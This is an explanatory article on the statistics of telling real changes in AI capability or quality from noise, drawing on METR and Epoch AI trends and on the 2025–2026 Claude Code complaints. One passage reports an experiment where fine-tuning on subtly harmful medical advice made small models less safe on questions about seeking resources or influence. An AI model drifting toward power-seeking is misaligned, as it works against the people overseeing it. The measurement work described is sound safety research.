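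### The worst week of the year

Choosing a time window after seeing the data creates the same problem. Suppose the lab runs 100 independent trials a week with a constant failure rate of 5%. One week it gets 11 failures instead of the expected 5. The chance of at least 11 in a given week is 1.1%, so this rise would be significant on an ordinary test.

But the lab noticed that week because it was the worst of 52. The chance that at least one week in a year has 11 or more failures is

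1 − (1 − 0.0115)⁵² = 45%

so nearly half of all years with no change would contain such a week.

The search is wider still if the analyst doesn't keep to calendar weeks. A bad run from Wednesday to Tuesday would attract just as much attention. A *scan statistic* is the largest number of failures in any window of a given length, wherever it starts. The last column below gives approximate probabilities for every window of 100 consecutive trials in the year's 5,200:

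| Failures in 100 trials | A week chosen beforehand | The worst of 52 calendar weeks | The worst 100 consecutive trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 or more | 1.1% | 45% | 88% |
| 13 or more | 0.15% | 7% | 32% |
| 15 or more | 0.01% | 0.7% | 5% |

An analyst who searched freely for the worst 100 trials would need about 15 failures, three times the expected number, before calling the result significant at the 5% level.

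If the analyst also tried windows of different lengths, simulation is easier than a formula. The analyst generates thousands of artificial years with a constant 5% failure rate, searches each one the same way as the real log, and records its most extreme window. The p-value is the share of artificial years with a window at least as extreme as the one found in the real log. The simulation has to repeat every choice the analyst made during the search, including checks of harm categories or models that looked normal.

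## Telling a jump in capability from noise

A lab that monitors failures can run hundreds of trials a week, but someone testing whether AI progress has sped up has far fewer data points, because each one is a model release. A longer benchmark makes each model's score more precise, but it doesn't add releases, and a trend needs several of them.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI, the research institute that makes the index, fitted its September 2026 trend lines to only 23 record-setting models released since March 2023. The evaluator METR tracks *time horizons*, the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR measures some releases late and may skip others because its capacity is limited.

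### Six releases and a trend line

Time horizons grow roughly exponentially, so analysts count progress in doublings. Suppose a lab releases six models two months apart, and each model's horizon typically lies half a doubling above or below the trend. The slope of the fitted line has a standard error of

σ / √( Σ(t − t̄)² )

where σ is the scatter, t is each release date and t̄ is the average date. The squared distances from the average add up to 70, so the standard error is 0.5/√70, or 0.06 doublings a month.

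Suppose earlier models had firmly established a doubling time of seven months, which is 0.143 doublings a month. A four-month doubling time is 0.25 doublings a month, only 1.8 standard errors higher, so a test at the 5% level would miss a real speed-up of that size more than half the time. If the fitted doubling time is exactly four months, its 95% interval runs from 2.7 to 7.5 months. These figures assume that the analyst knows how much the points scatter around the trend. If the analyst has to estimate the scatter from the same six points, the difference must reach 2.8 standard errors, instead of 1.96, to be significant at the 5% level.

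Waiting for more releases helps more than fitting extra releases into the same period. Two more models on the same schedule would cut the standard error to 0.039 and raise the power to about 80%, while eleven models in the original ten months would cut the standard error only to 0.048.

METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, but noted that progress might have sped up in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months. Only six data points supported the faster pace, too few to establish it. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about a later update, reports a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, so the early hint was right.

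### Choosing the break date

The calculation above assumes that the analyst knew beforehand when the faster pace might have begun, for example because a lab had announced a new training method. An analyst who tries many dates and keeps the one with the sharpest bend can mistake chance for a real change, as could the lab that noticed its worst week of the year.

Suppose a long series has no bend, and the analyst tries every break date in the middle 70% of it. The sharpest bend will exceed 1.96 standard errors almost 20% of the time, not 5%. To keep false alarms at 5%, the threshold has to be about 2.5 standard errors. These approximate figures assume independent scatter of known size. If the analyst also allows a sudden change of level at the break, the search has more freedom and the threshold has to be higher still.

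A large change in slope can also have weak evidence behind it. Korenblit, a data science undergraduate, fitted a line with one bend to METR's time horizons and found that the slope became more than seven times as steep in early 2024. But a straight line fitted almost as well. A comparison of trend shapes gave the bent line 64% of the weight over the straight one, which Korenblit described as only a slight preference.

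### Records, best runs and all-or-nothing scores

Record scores also occur by chance. If n scores are exchangeable, meaning every order is equally likely, the last is the highest with probability 1/n. Ten equally good models will set 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10 = 2.9 records on average, counting the first model, and a chart that shows only the records will rise from left to right. Releasing models more often produces such records faster. For the more than 100 reasoning models in Epoch AI's September data, the same sum gives about five records, but there were 13, so those models really did improve.

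A lab can also create an apparent gain by choosing which run to report. The best of five runs of the same model scores, on average, 1.2 standard deviations above the model's mean. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, reporting the best one adds an average of 1.7 points. If the lab ran an equally good older model only once, the new model will appear better five times out of six, because each of the six runs is equally likely to score highest. Trying five prompts and publishing the best result has a similar effect.

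All-or-nothing scoring magnifies gains that are real but smooth. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a model has to get every step right, and its errors are independent. Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 97% lifts the success rate on the task from 12% to 54%. In this example, each release halves the error rate of the one before:

| Release | Error rate per step | Success on the 20-step task |
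|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 1% |
| B | 10% | 12% |
| C | 5% | 36% |
| D | 2.5% | 60% |
| E | 1.25% | 78% |

The right-hand column looks like a slow start followed by a surge, although the improvement was steady. Scoring individual steps would show the steady improvement, and so would measuring the model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, because halving the error rate roughly doubles that length. This is a good reason to prefer time horizons to success rates on a fixed set of long tasks.

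The surge is still real for a user who needs the whole task done. Willison (2026) described GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 as an inflection point, where incremental improvements crossed "an invisible capability line" and made many harder coding problems solvable. In the interview *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, the OpenAI researcher likewise attributed the feeling of sudden progress to reliability passing the point where the tools become useful.

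### A rise too large for chance

ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test made up of interactive environments. When it launched in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people could solve every environment while the best models scored under 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

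Luck cannot plausibly explain this. If a test had only 20 environments, a model with a 1% chance of solving each would solve 14 of them less than once in a billion billion tests. Choosing the best of several runs could not make up the difference either.

Changing the setup, though, raised the same model's score by 30 points, more than the difference between rival models. Mowshowitz reports 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup, which is higher than Astra's score on that setup but lower than Astra's score on the adapted one. An analyst who compared the March scores with the 100% would be mixing a change in the models with a change in the test.

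Even a rise from 1% to 70% can come from gradual improvement in the underlying ability. If the environments behaved like the 20-step tasks above, success per step would have risen from 79% to 98%, which is still a large improvement for eight months.

### The speed-up around 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides the best evidence of a change in the pace of progress. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity, to each of four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to the early part of a series and checked how well the curve predicted the following six months, a test that a curve that had only followed the noise would usually fail. It then added another data point and repeated the test.

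Progress had sped up on three of the four measures (the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks). Fitting one straight line to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another to all other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. It also repeated the analysis on daily values so that more frequent releases would not be mistaken for faster progress, and the main conclusions held.

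The fourth measure, a coding test called WeirdML in which models get five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change in trend reliably. The three measures that did accelerate cover mostly programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically and labs have concentrated their training. They also cover many of the same models, so their results are not independent.

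Epoch AI's September update puts the pace of the ECI at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. Its published scores allow a rough check, with the standard errors calculated here from the scatter around each line:

| Record-setting models | Number | Points per year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 13 | 14.2 | 0.6 |
| Other | 10 | 6.4 | 1.2 |
| Other, without GPT-4 | 9 | 10.8 | 0.4 |

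The gap between the top two rows is almost six standard errors, far beyond the stricter threshold for a break date chosen after seeing the data. But the size of the gap depends heavily on GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, almost a year before any other model in its group, and has an uncertain score (90% interval 121 to 130). Epoch AI reasonably starts with GPT-4, which it considers the first truly frontier model in the data. Without GPT-4, reasoning models improved 1.3 times as fast as the others instead of 2.2 times. Part of the speed-up may therefore have begun in early 2024, before the first reasoning models came out that September.

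A single frontier line can also hide differences between companies. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in a late-2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) that the 2024 break was in OpenAI's models, which held most of the records at the time. Anthropic's models showed no break until late 2025. Each company's pace roughly doubled once. If so, Anthropic's acceleration could have come from adopting the same change in training methods later, rather than from AI speeding up AI research.

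METR studied that possibility directly in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but outsiders can check little of the assessment. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR rejected a one-off jump with no change in slope. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's models with different subsets included, and found that a jump at the large Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fit the data quite well. With so few models, the choice of which to include can determine whether an analyst sees a jump or a change in slope.

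Epoch AI publishes a band in which the next record score should fall. For a record-setting model released on December 3, 2026, the trend predicts a score of 168.8, with a 90% band from 165.2 to 175.0. The band is as wide as eight months of progress, so a model could score several months ahead of the trend without being good evidence of a new jump.

### How far to trust the time horizons

The time-horizon series has drawn more criticism than the ECI, but not every flaw affects the estimated pace of progress. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined the uncertainty in the human working times. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. An error that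 multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the doubling time.

Errors are worse when they affect recent models more than older ones. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models more than those of earlier ones. The correction lowered some horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. ErnestScribbler also points out that if the people who attempted the harder tasks were more skilled, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and the doubling time could be wrong. Nobody outside METR can test for this bias.

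Few tasks are long enough to distinguish the strongest models. *How to game the METR plot* counts 14 in the range that mattered most, so one more success raises the success rate there by seven percentage points. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, the largest source of METR's tasks, have public solutions. If newer models have seen more of these solutions in training, their measured time horizons are too long and the trend is too steep. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that capabilities relevant to AI research and development are becoming harder to measure.

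Individual data points therefore need caution. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours in February 2026, twice that of the leading model two months earlier. If the time horizon doubles every 3.5 months, the trend accounts for 0.57 of that doubling and leaves 0.43 unexplained. If models vary independently around the trend with a standard deviation of half a doubling, the difference between two models has a standard deviation of 0.71 doublings, which is larger than the unexplained 0.43.

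Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for an AI than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

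This could exaggerate a break in 2024, because models were crossing the easy stretch around then. Understanding AI gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. But the horizon doubled faster on the harder stretch, about every 3.4 months between o1 and Opus 4.6, compared with every 6.3 months between GPT-4 and o1. The scale alone therefore doesn't explain the faster pace since 2024, and Fithian's result makes that pace more impressive.

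### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the *loss*, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight segments to the data, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

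Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's range for this ratio is about four to ten, depending on the fit. The ratio is uncertain partly because the early slope is small. If the later slope stays at 0.156, the ratio is four when the early slope is 0.039 and ten when it is 0.016. The difference between the slopes changes much less, from 0.12 to 0.14 a year.

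Chance alone is unlikely to have produced the break. At the fitted slopes, the loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months after February 2026, more than in the three to four years before. A change in measurement is a more serious possibility. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artifact, and OpenAI admits the text sample is small, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve. Every model was tested on the same sample, so much of the sampling error should cancel in comparisons between models.

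OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that divides text into the pieces a model predicts, with GPT-4o in 2024, and may not have corrected for the change. This could distort the early slope, and therefore the ratio, but it could not create a bend in 2026.

Even a real break in the trend need not mean a lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz observes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, a large model from a year earlier. Some of the fall in 2026 therefore only returned OpenAI to a loss it had already reached. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. METR's fitted slopes imply that the loss fell by an average of about 0.045 a year from 2022 to November 2026, only about twice the early slope.

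Anthropic's data fit this explanation fairly well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published the company's loss curve in December. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, but the change was less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had already been falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies used different text, so their numbers are not directly comparable. OpenAI's next models will be more informative, because its loss should fall by about another 0.08 over six months if the steep slope continues, but by only about 0.01 if the old slope returns.

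Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that pretraining loss does not measure. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) list this among four limitations that OpenAI acknowledged. Another is that nobody knows how low the loss can go, which makes it hard to tell how much a given fall matters.

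According to Techkoll, METR wrote on December 5, 2026 that neither the ECI nor its own capability index showed a break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use a longer answer, and that this ability can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely moves. The lack of a break in the indices is weak evidence against a recent speed-up in capability, because there are few releases to test. Epoch AI's September data contained only four record-setting models from February 2026 onward.

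## Confirming or rejecting an alarm: the complaints about Claude Code

An analyst who suspects that a model already in use has become worse can run more trials the same day, whereas one who suspects that AI progress has sped up may have to wait months for another model. The analyst should run those extra trials before announcing anything, because most first alarms are false when real shifts are rare.

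Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of weeks contain a real shift, and that a lab's weekly test has 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. The lab repeats the test on fresh data after every alarm. On average, 1,000 weeks would look like this:

| | Weeks with a shift | Weeks without one | Chance that a shift is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weeks | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| One alarm | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| Two alarms | 12.8 | 2.5 | 84% |

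The test raises an alarm in 5% of weeks without a shift and 80% of weeks with one, but weeks without a shift are so much more common that most alarms are false. If the repeat test raises no alarm, the chance of a real shift falls to 6%. Some chance remains because the test misses one shift in five.

The 84% figure holds only if a false alarm in one test makes a false alarm in the next no more likely. If half of the false alarms come from a lasting fault in the test, such as a judge that has become stricter, those alarms will all recur. A second alarm would then raise the chance of a real shift to only 33%.

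A real shift can also end before anyone repeats the test. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's notice that a faulty software rollout had degraded some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers for 56.5 hours that August. A team that retested a week later would have found nothing wrong.

### How to confirm an alarm

1. Decide how many new trials to run and what difference will count as confirmation. Plan for a smaller change than the alarm showed, because a change that someone noticed for its size usually shrinks on retesting.
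2. Count only the new trials. Adding the ones that raised the alarm would carry their luck into the result.
3. Run the old version alongside the new one, on the same tasks and in random order, so that a busy server or a changed judge affects both.
4. Add a no-change control by running one version twice under two labels. If the two results differ by more than chance allows, the fault is in the test.
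5. Add a known degradation, such as a weaker model. If the test can't detect that, a negative result for the new version means little.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) shows why these steps matter. Kaplan gave two small open models extra training on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and tested whether they became less safe in other ways. In a preliminary run, one model's rate of safe answers to questions about seeking unneeded resources or influence fell by about 18 points. Because that run had determined which topics to study, Kaplan wrote new questions, and on these the rate fell by 12 points. The same unmodified model's scores also differed by up to about 3 points between servers. An analyst who wasn't running an old version alongside could mistake that difference for a change in the model.

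For the no-change control, Kaplan put the same questions twice to each of 40 combinations of model and settings. The two sets of answers differed significantly in 2 of the 40, exactly the 5% expected. But with only 40 comparisons, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 1.4% to 16.5%, the Wilson interval given earlier for 2 failures in 40 trials.

User complaints have no such control, although one developer ran something like one by accident. On Hacker News, BoorishBears, who runs a product built on language models, describes announcing improvements that had not gone live. Users immediately praised the return of the "missing" performance.

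### A bug in 0.8% of requests

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in feedback, but it eventually found three overlapping bugs, which *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes. Starting on August 5, one bug sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 increased the share of misrouted requests, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

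Anthropic wrote that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. To see what evaluations could have detected, assume that Claude normally succeeds at half of its tasks and that the wrong server cuts this to 30%. The sample-size formula for two rates then gives:

| Share of requests on the wrong servers | Fall in the overall success rate | Trials per version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.16 points | 1.5 million |
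| 16% | 3.2 points | 3,800 |
| 100% | 20 points | 90 |

No realistic test of overall quality would have found the bug in its first three weeks. Comparing the two kinds of server directly (bottom row) would have taken about 90 trials on each, but someone would first have had to suspect the servers. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve real users.

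The routing was also "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to get the same server again. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for having Claude write software, had at least one misrouted message, but some had many. Stickiness concentrated the failures among those users, which helps to explain why the complaints seemed contradictory.

Suppose each user gives Claude 20 tasks, one server handles them all, and the user complains if 6 or fewer succeed. With the success rates assumed above, 5.8% of users would complain even without a bug. With 0.8% of users on the wrong servers, 6.2% would complain, and only about one complaint in 13 would come from users affected by the bug. With 16% on the wrong servers, 14.6% would complain, and two-thirds of complaints would come from affected users. Nobody could have detected the early increase, but the later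 one would have been obvious. Complaints did jump on August 29, though Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's change.

Some complaints are informative even in small numbers. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A working model almost never does this, so a handful of these reports is much stronger evidence of a fault than hundreds of reports that Claude seems less intelligent. Anthropic now tests for unexpected characters before it releases a change.

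### MarginLab's alarm in January 2026

That postmortem prompted MarginLab, a group with no ties to the AI developers, to start a public tracker. According to qwesr123's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, the tracker runs the latest release of Claude Code every day on a subset of an established programming benchmark and checks for statistically significant declines.

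In late January 2026 the tracker reported one. Claude Code had passed 54% of 655 trials, at about 50 a day, compared with a baseline of 58%. In the discussion on Hacker News, a user called crazygringo objected that MarginLab seemed to allow for uncertainty in only one of the two figures. The objection changes the result:

| Assumption about the 58% baseline | Standard error of the difference | Ratio | p-value |
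|---|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 1.9 points | 2.1 | 4% |
| As uncertain as the new figure | 2.7 points | 1.5 | 14% |

The tracker's 14-point threshold for a single day suggests that crazygringo was right. The formula gives 14 points when 50 trials are compared with an exact baseline, but about 19 when two samples of 50 are compared. For a four-point fall to be significant, the baseline would have needed about 6,500 trials, or more than four months of daily runs, but the tracker's chart began on January 8. The published percentages are also rounded, and if the unrounded fall was less than 3.8 points, it was not significant even with an exact baseline.

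MarginLab seems to rerun the same 50 tasks, which favors the alarm, because an analyst interested only in those tasks can treat them as fixed. Tasks that Claude Code always passes or always fails then add no noise. If runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the 2.7 points in the table shrink to 1.9, and the fall becomes significant again. But the tracker tests daily, weekly and monthly results as they arrive, and this repeated testing raises its false-alarm rate. An analyst would need the results for each task to confirm or reject the alarm.

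Thariq, from Anthropic's Claude Code team, replied in the discussion that a bug in the software around the model had gone live on January 26 and that the team had removed it on January 28. The bug is unlikely to explain the whole alarm. If it affected three daily runs, or 150 of the 655 trials, the pass rate in those runs would have had to fall by more than 17 points to lower the overall rate by four points. Thariq didn't say how much the bug had lowered performance, so he confirmed that it existed but not that it caused the decline the tracker reported.

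MarginLab could have tested the alarm by running an older release of Claude Code, which users can still install, alongside the latest one. Both would run on the current servers. If both releases had become worse, the likely cause would be the model or the servers, and if only the latest had, the likely cause would be the Claude Code software. Another participant, antirez, suggested running the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same tasks to see what a switch to a cheaper model would look like. That run would have served as the known degradation.

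The main obstacle is money. A co-author of SWE-bench, the benchmark family the tasks come from, recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day, which is at least 30 times the current number of trials. In an earlier exchange on Hacker News, the tracker's maker acknowledged that the daily intervals were too wide to be very useful, and put the cost at $100 to $150 a day without a subscription. That is $2 to $3 a trial if it refers to the existing 50 tasks. At a 50% pass rate, detecting a three-point fall takes about 4,400 unpaired trials of each version. For each version, those trials would cost roughly $9,000 to $13,000, or take 88 days at 50 trials a day.

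### Three changes in the spring of 2026

A few weeks later, users were complaining again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes in its products:

| Change | Dates | Where it did harm |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | For users who kept the default |
| A bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | In sessions left idle for over an hour |
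| An instruction to write less | April 16 to 20 | In coding tasks generally |

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic again could not easily distinguish the complaints from normal variation, and its own evaluations did not reproduce the problems.

More trials would not necessarily have helped detect the deletion bug. An evaluation that starts every task in a new session and works straight through never leaves a session idle for an hour, so it cannot detect the bug however many trials it runs. Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug from Anthropic's staff. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

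The instruction to write less raised a problem of statistical power. Anthropic tested it for several weeks and saw no decline. After the complaints, it removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If the drop was three percentage points from a pass rate near 50%, detecting it with an unpaired test takes the 4,400 trials per version mentioned above. If it was 3% of the pass rate, or 1.5 points, detecting it takes about 17,000 per version. Running the same tasks with and without the line would reduce the number of trials needed in either case.

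One drop in a wide set of evaluations could be a false alarm. A drop in both models is more convincing, though the two drops are not fully independent because they came from the same evaluation. Anthropic removed the instruction immediately, which was sensible because removing it by mistake would only have made answers longer. A public claim that a product has become worse needs stronger evidence than a change its developer can easily undo does.

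MarginLab's tracker raised no alarm at the height of the complaints. On April 6, while the lower reasoning effort and the deletion bug were both live, StanAngeloff noted in *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates* that the tracker's status was "Nominal". This was weak evidence that nothing was wrong, because even with a full month of 1,500 trials and an equally large baseline, the tracker would detect a three-point fall only 38% of the time.

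Other measurements might have revealed the change in reasoning effort sooner. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the tracker also publishes output length, running time and the number of tool calls. If output length typically varies from task to task by half its average, about 100 trials per version would be enough to detect a 20% fall, compared with thousands for a small change in the pass rate. Shorter output isn't necessarily worse, but an analyst who saw a sudden fall would have known what to investigate.

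### Complaints that were partly or wholly wrong

Willison (2026) concluded that the spring's complaints were "grounded in real problems", but some of the evidence people gave for them was poor. On April 12, according to bratao (2026), the makers of the BridgeBench benchmark announced that Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on their hallucination test had fallen from 83% to 68%. They called this proof that Anthropic had "nerfed" (deliberately weakened) the model.

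Blockport's *BridgeBench Claim Claude Opus 4.6 'Nerfed' Criticized* reports the computer scientist Paul Calcraft's objection that the earlier score came from 6 tasks and the later one from 30. BeInCrypto quotes him as calling the BridgeBench claim "incredibly bad science". On the six tasks in both runs, the score was 85.4%, down from about 87% according to MEXC, so nearly all of the apparent decline came from changing the test. These two scores seem to have been calculated differently from the 83%, which also came from those six tasks.

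The date also casts doubt on the claim, since on April 12 Anthropic had already reversed the first two changes and had not yet made the third. People can easily accept a false alarm at such a time because they already have good reason to believe that something is wrong.

A more careful complaint mixed real and apparent changes. Wallstreetcn's *Claude Code "Flops" After Update, Thinking Depth Plummets 67%* (2026) describes an analysis of 6,852 session logs by Stella Laurenzo, AMD's director of AI. Laurenzo concluded that since February, Claude's depth of thinking had fallen by 67% and it was reading files 70% less often before editing them. bcherny, who works on Claude Code, answered that a change in February had hidden the thinking from users' screens but hadn't reduced it. So anything Laurenzo inferred from missing text could reflect a change in recording. But hiding text wouldn't explain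 why Claude read fewer files, and Anthropic did reduce the default reasoning effort in March. The logs supported part of the complaint, but they couldn't establish that the decline began in February.

### How to support a claim that nothing changed

Failing to confirm an alarm doesn't show that nothing changed. If MarginLab's baseline was as uncertain as its January figure, the 95% interval for the change ran from a fall of 9.4 points to a rise of 1.4, so the data were compatible with both no change and a serious decline.

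To support a claim of no change, an analyst can use an *equivalence test*. Before collecting data, the analyst sets a margin, the largest change that would be too small to matter. The analyst can claim equivalence if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because the method is equivalent to two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, one to rule out a fall larger than the margin and the other to rule out a rise that large.

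Showing that two versions are equivalent takes many trials. If both have a true pass rate of 50%, an 80% chance of establishing that their rates are within 3 points of each other requires about 4,800 unpaired trials per version. A margin of 5 points requires about 1,700.

An analyst has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because almost any result will pass if the margin is wide enough. The 90% interval for the January change ran from −8.5 to +0.5 points, so someone who chose a margin of 9 points afterwards could claim that Claude Code had not changed. The right margin depends on how large a change the developer would act on. Anthropic withdrew an instruction over a 3% drop, so a margin of 5 points would have been too wide for its purposes.

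Kaplan instead reports the narrowest margin each result would support and leaves readers to judge whether it is narrow enough. Kaplan treated 5 points as "no effect" when planning the experiments but acknowledges not having fixed that margin before taking measurements, so the results are better read as limits on the size of a change than as formal equivalence tests.

One of them also shows that a finding of "no change" can be narrow. Kaplan trained a model on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful, then compared it with the same model trained only on correct advice. When the models reasoned before answering, their rates of safe answers about seeking resources or influence differed by 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from −3.2 to +1.4. That interval is well within 5 points, although the differences of up to 3 points between servers could take it outside. With reasoning switched off,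 the model trained on harmful advice gave safe answers 30 points less often. The training had changed the model considerably, but reasoning kept nearly all of the change out of its answers.

A finding of equivalence therefore applies only to the settings the analyst tested. Kaplan recommends testing safety with reasoning both on and off, since operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money. A model that passed with long reasoning would need a new test after a change like the one Anthropic made to Claude Code's default in March.

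### What a report of an alarm should state

Anthropic recommends publishing a standard error with every evaluation score. A report that something has become worse needs more than that:

- the product, version and settings, including the amount of reasoning, and the dates of both periods;
- the number of trials and of different tasks in each period, including the baseline;
- the difference, with an interval that allows for uncertainty in both figures;
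- the threshold, when the analyst chose it, and how many other comparisons or looks there were;
- the results of any repeat on fresh data, with the no-change control and the known degradation;
- the suspected cause, with the evidence for it kept separate from the evidence that anything changed.

For the January alarm, a fair report might have read as follows:

Claude Code passed 54% of 655 trials this month, compared with a baseline of 58%. If the baseline is about as uncertain as the new figure, the change could be anything from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 1. We check the results every day, which makes a false alarm more likely, and we have not yet repeated the test with an older release. Anthropic has fixed a bug that was live from January 26 to 28, but we don't know how much of the fall it caused.
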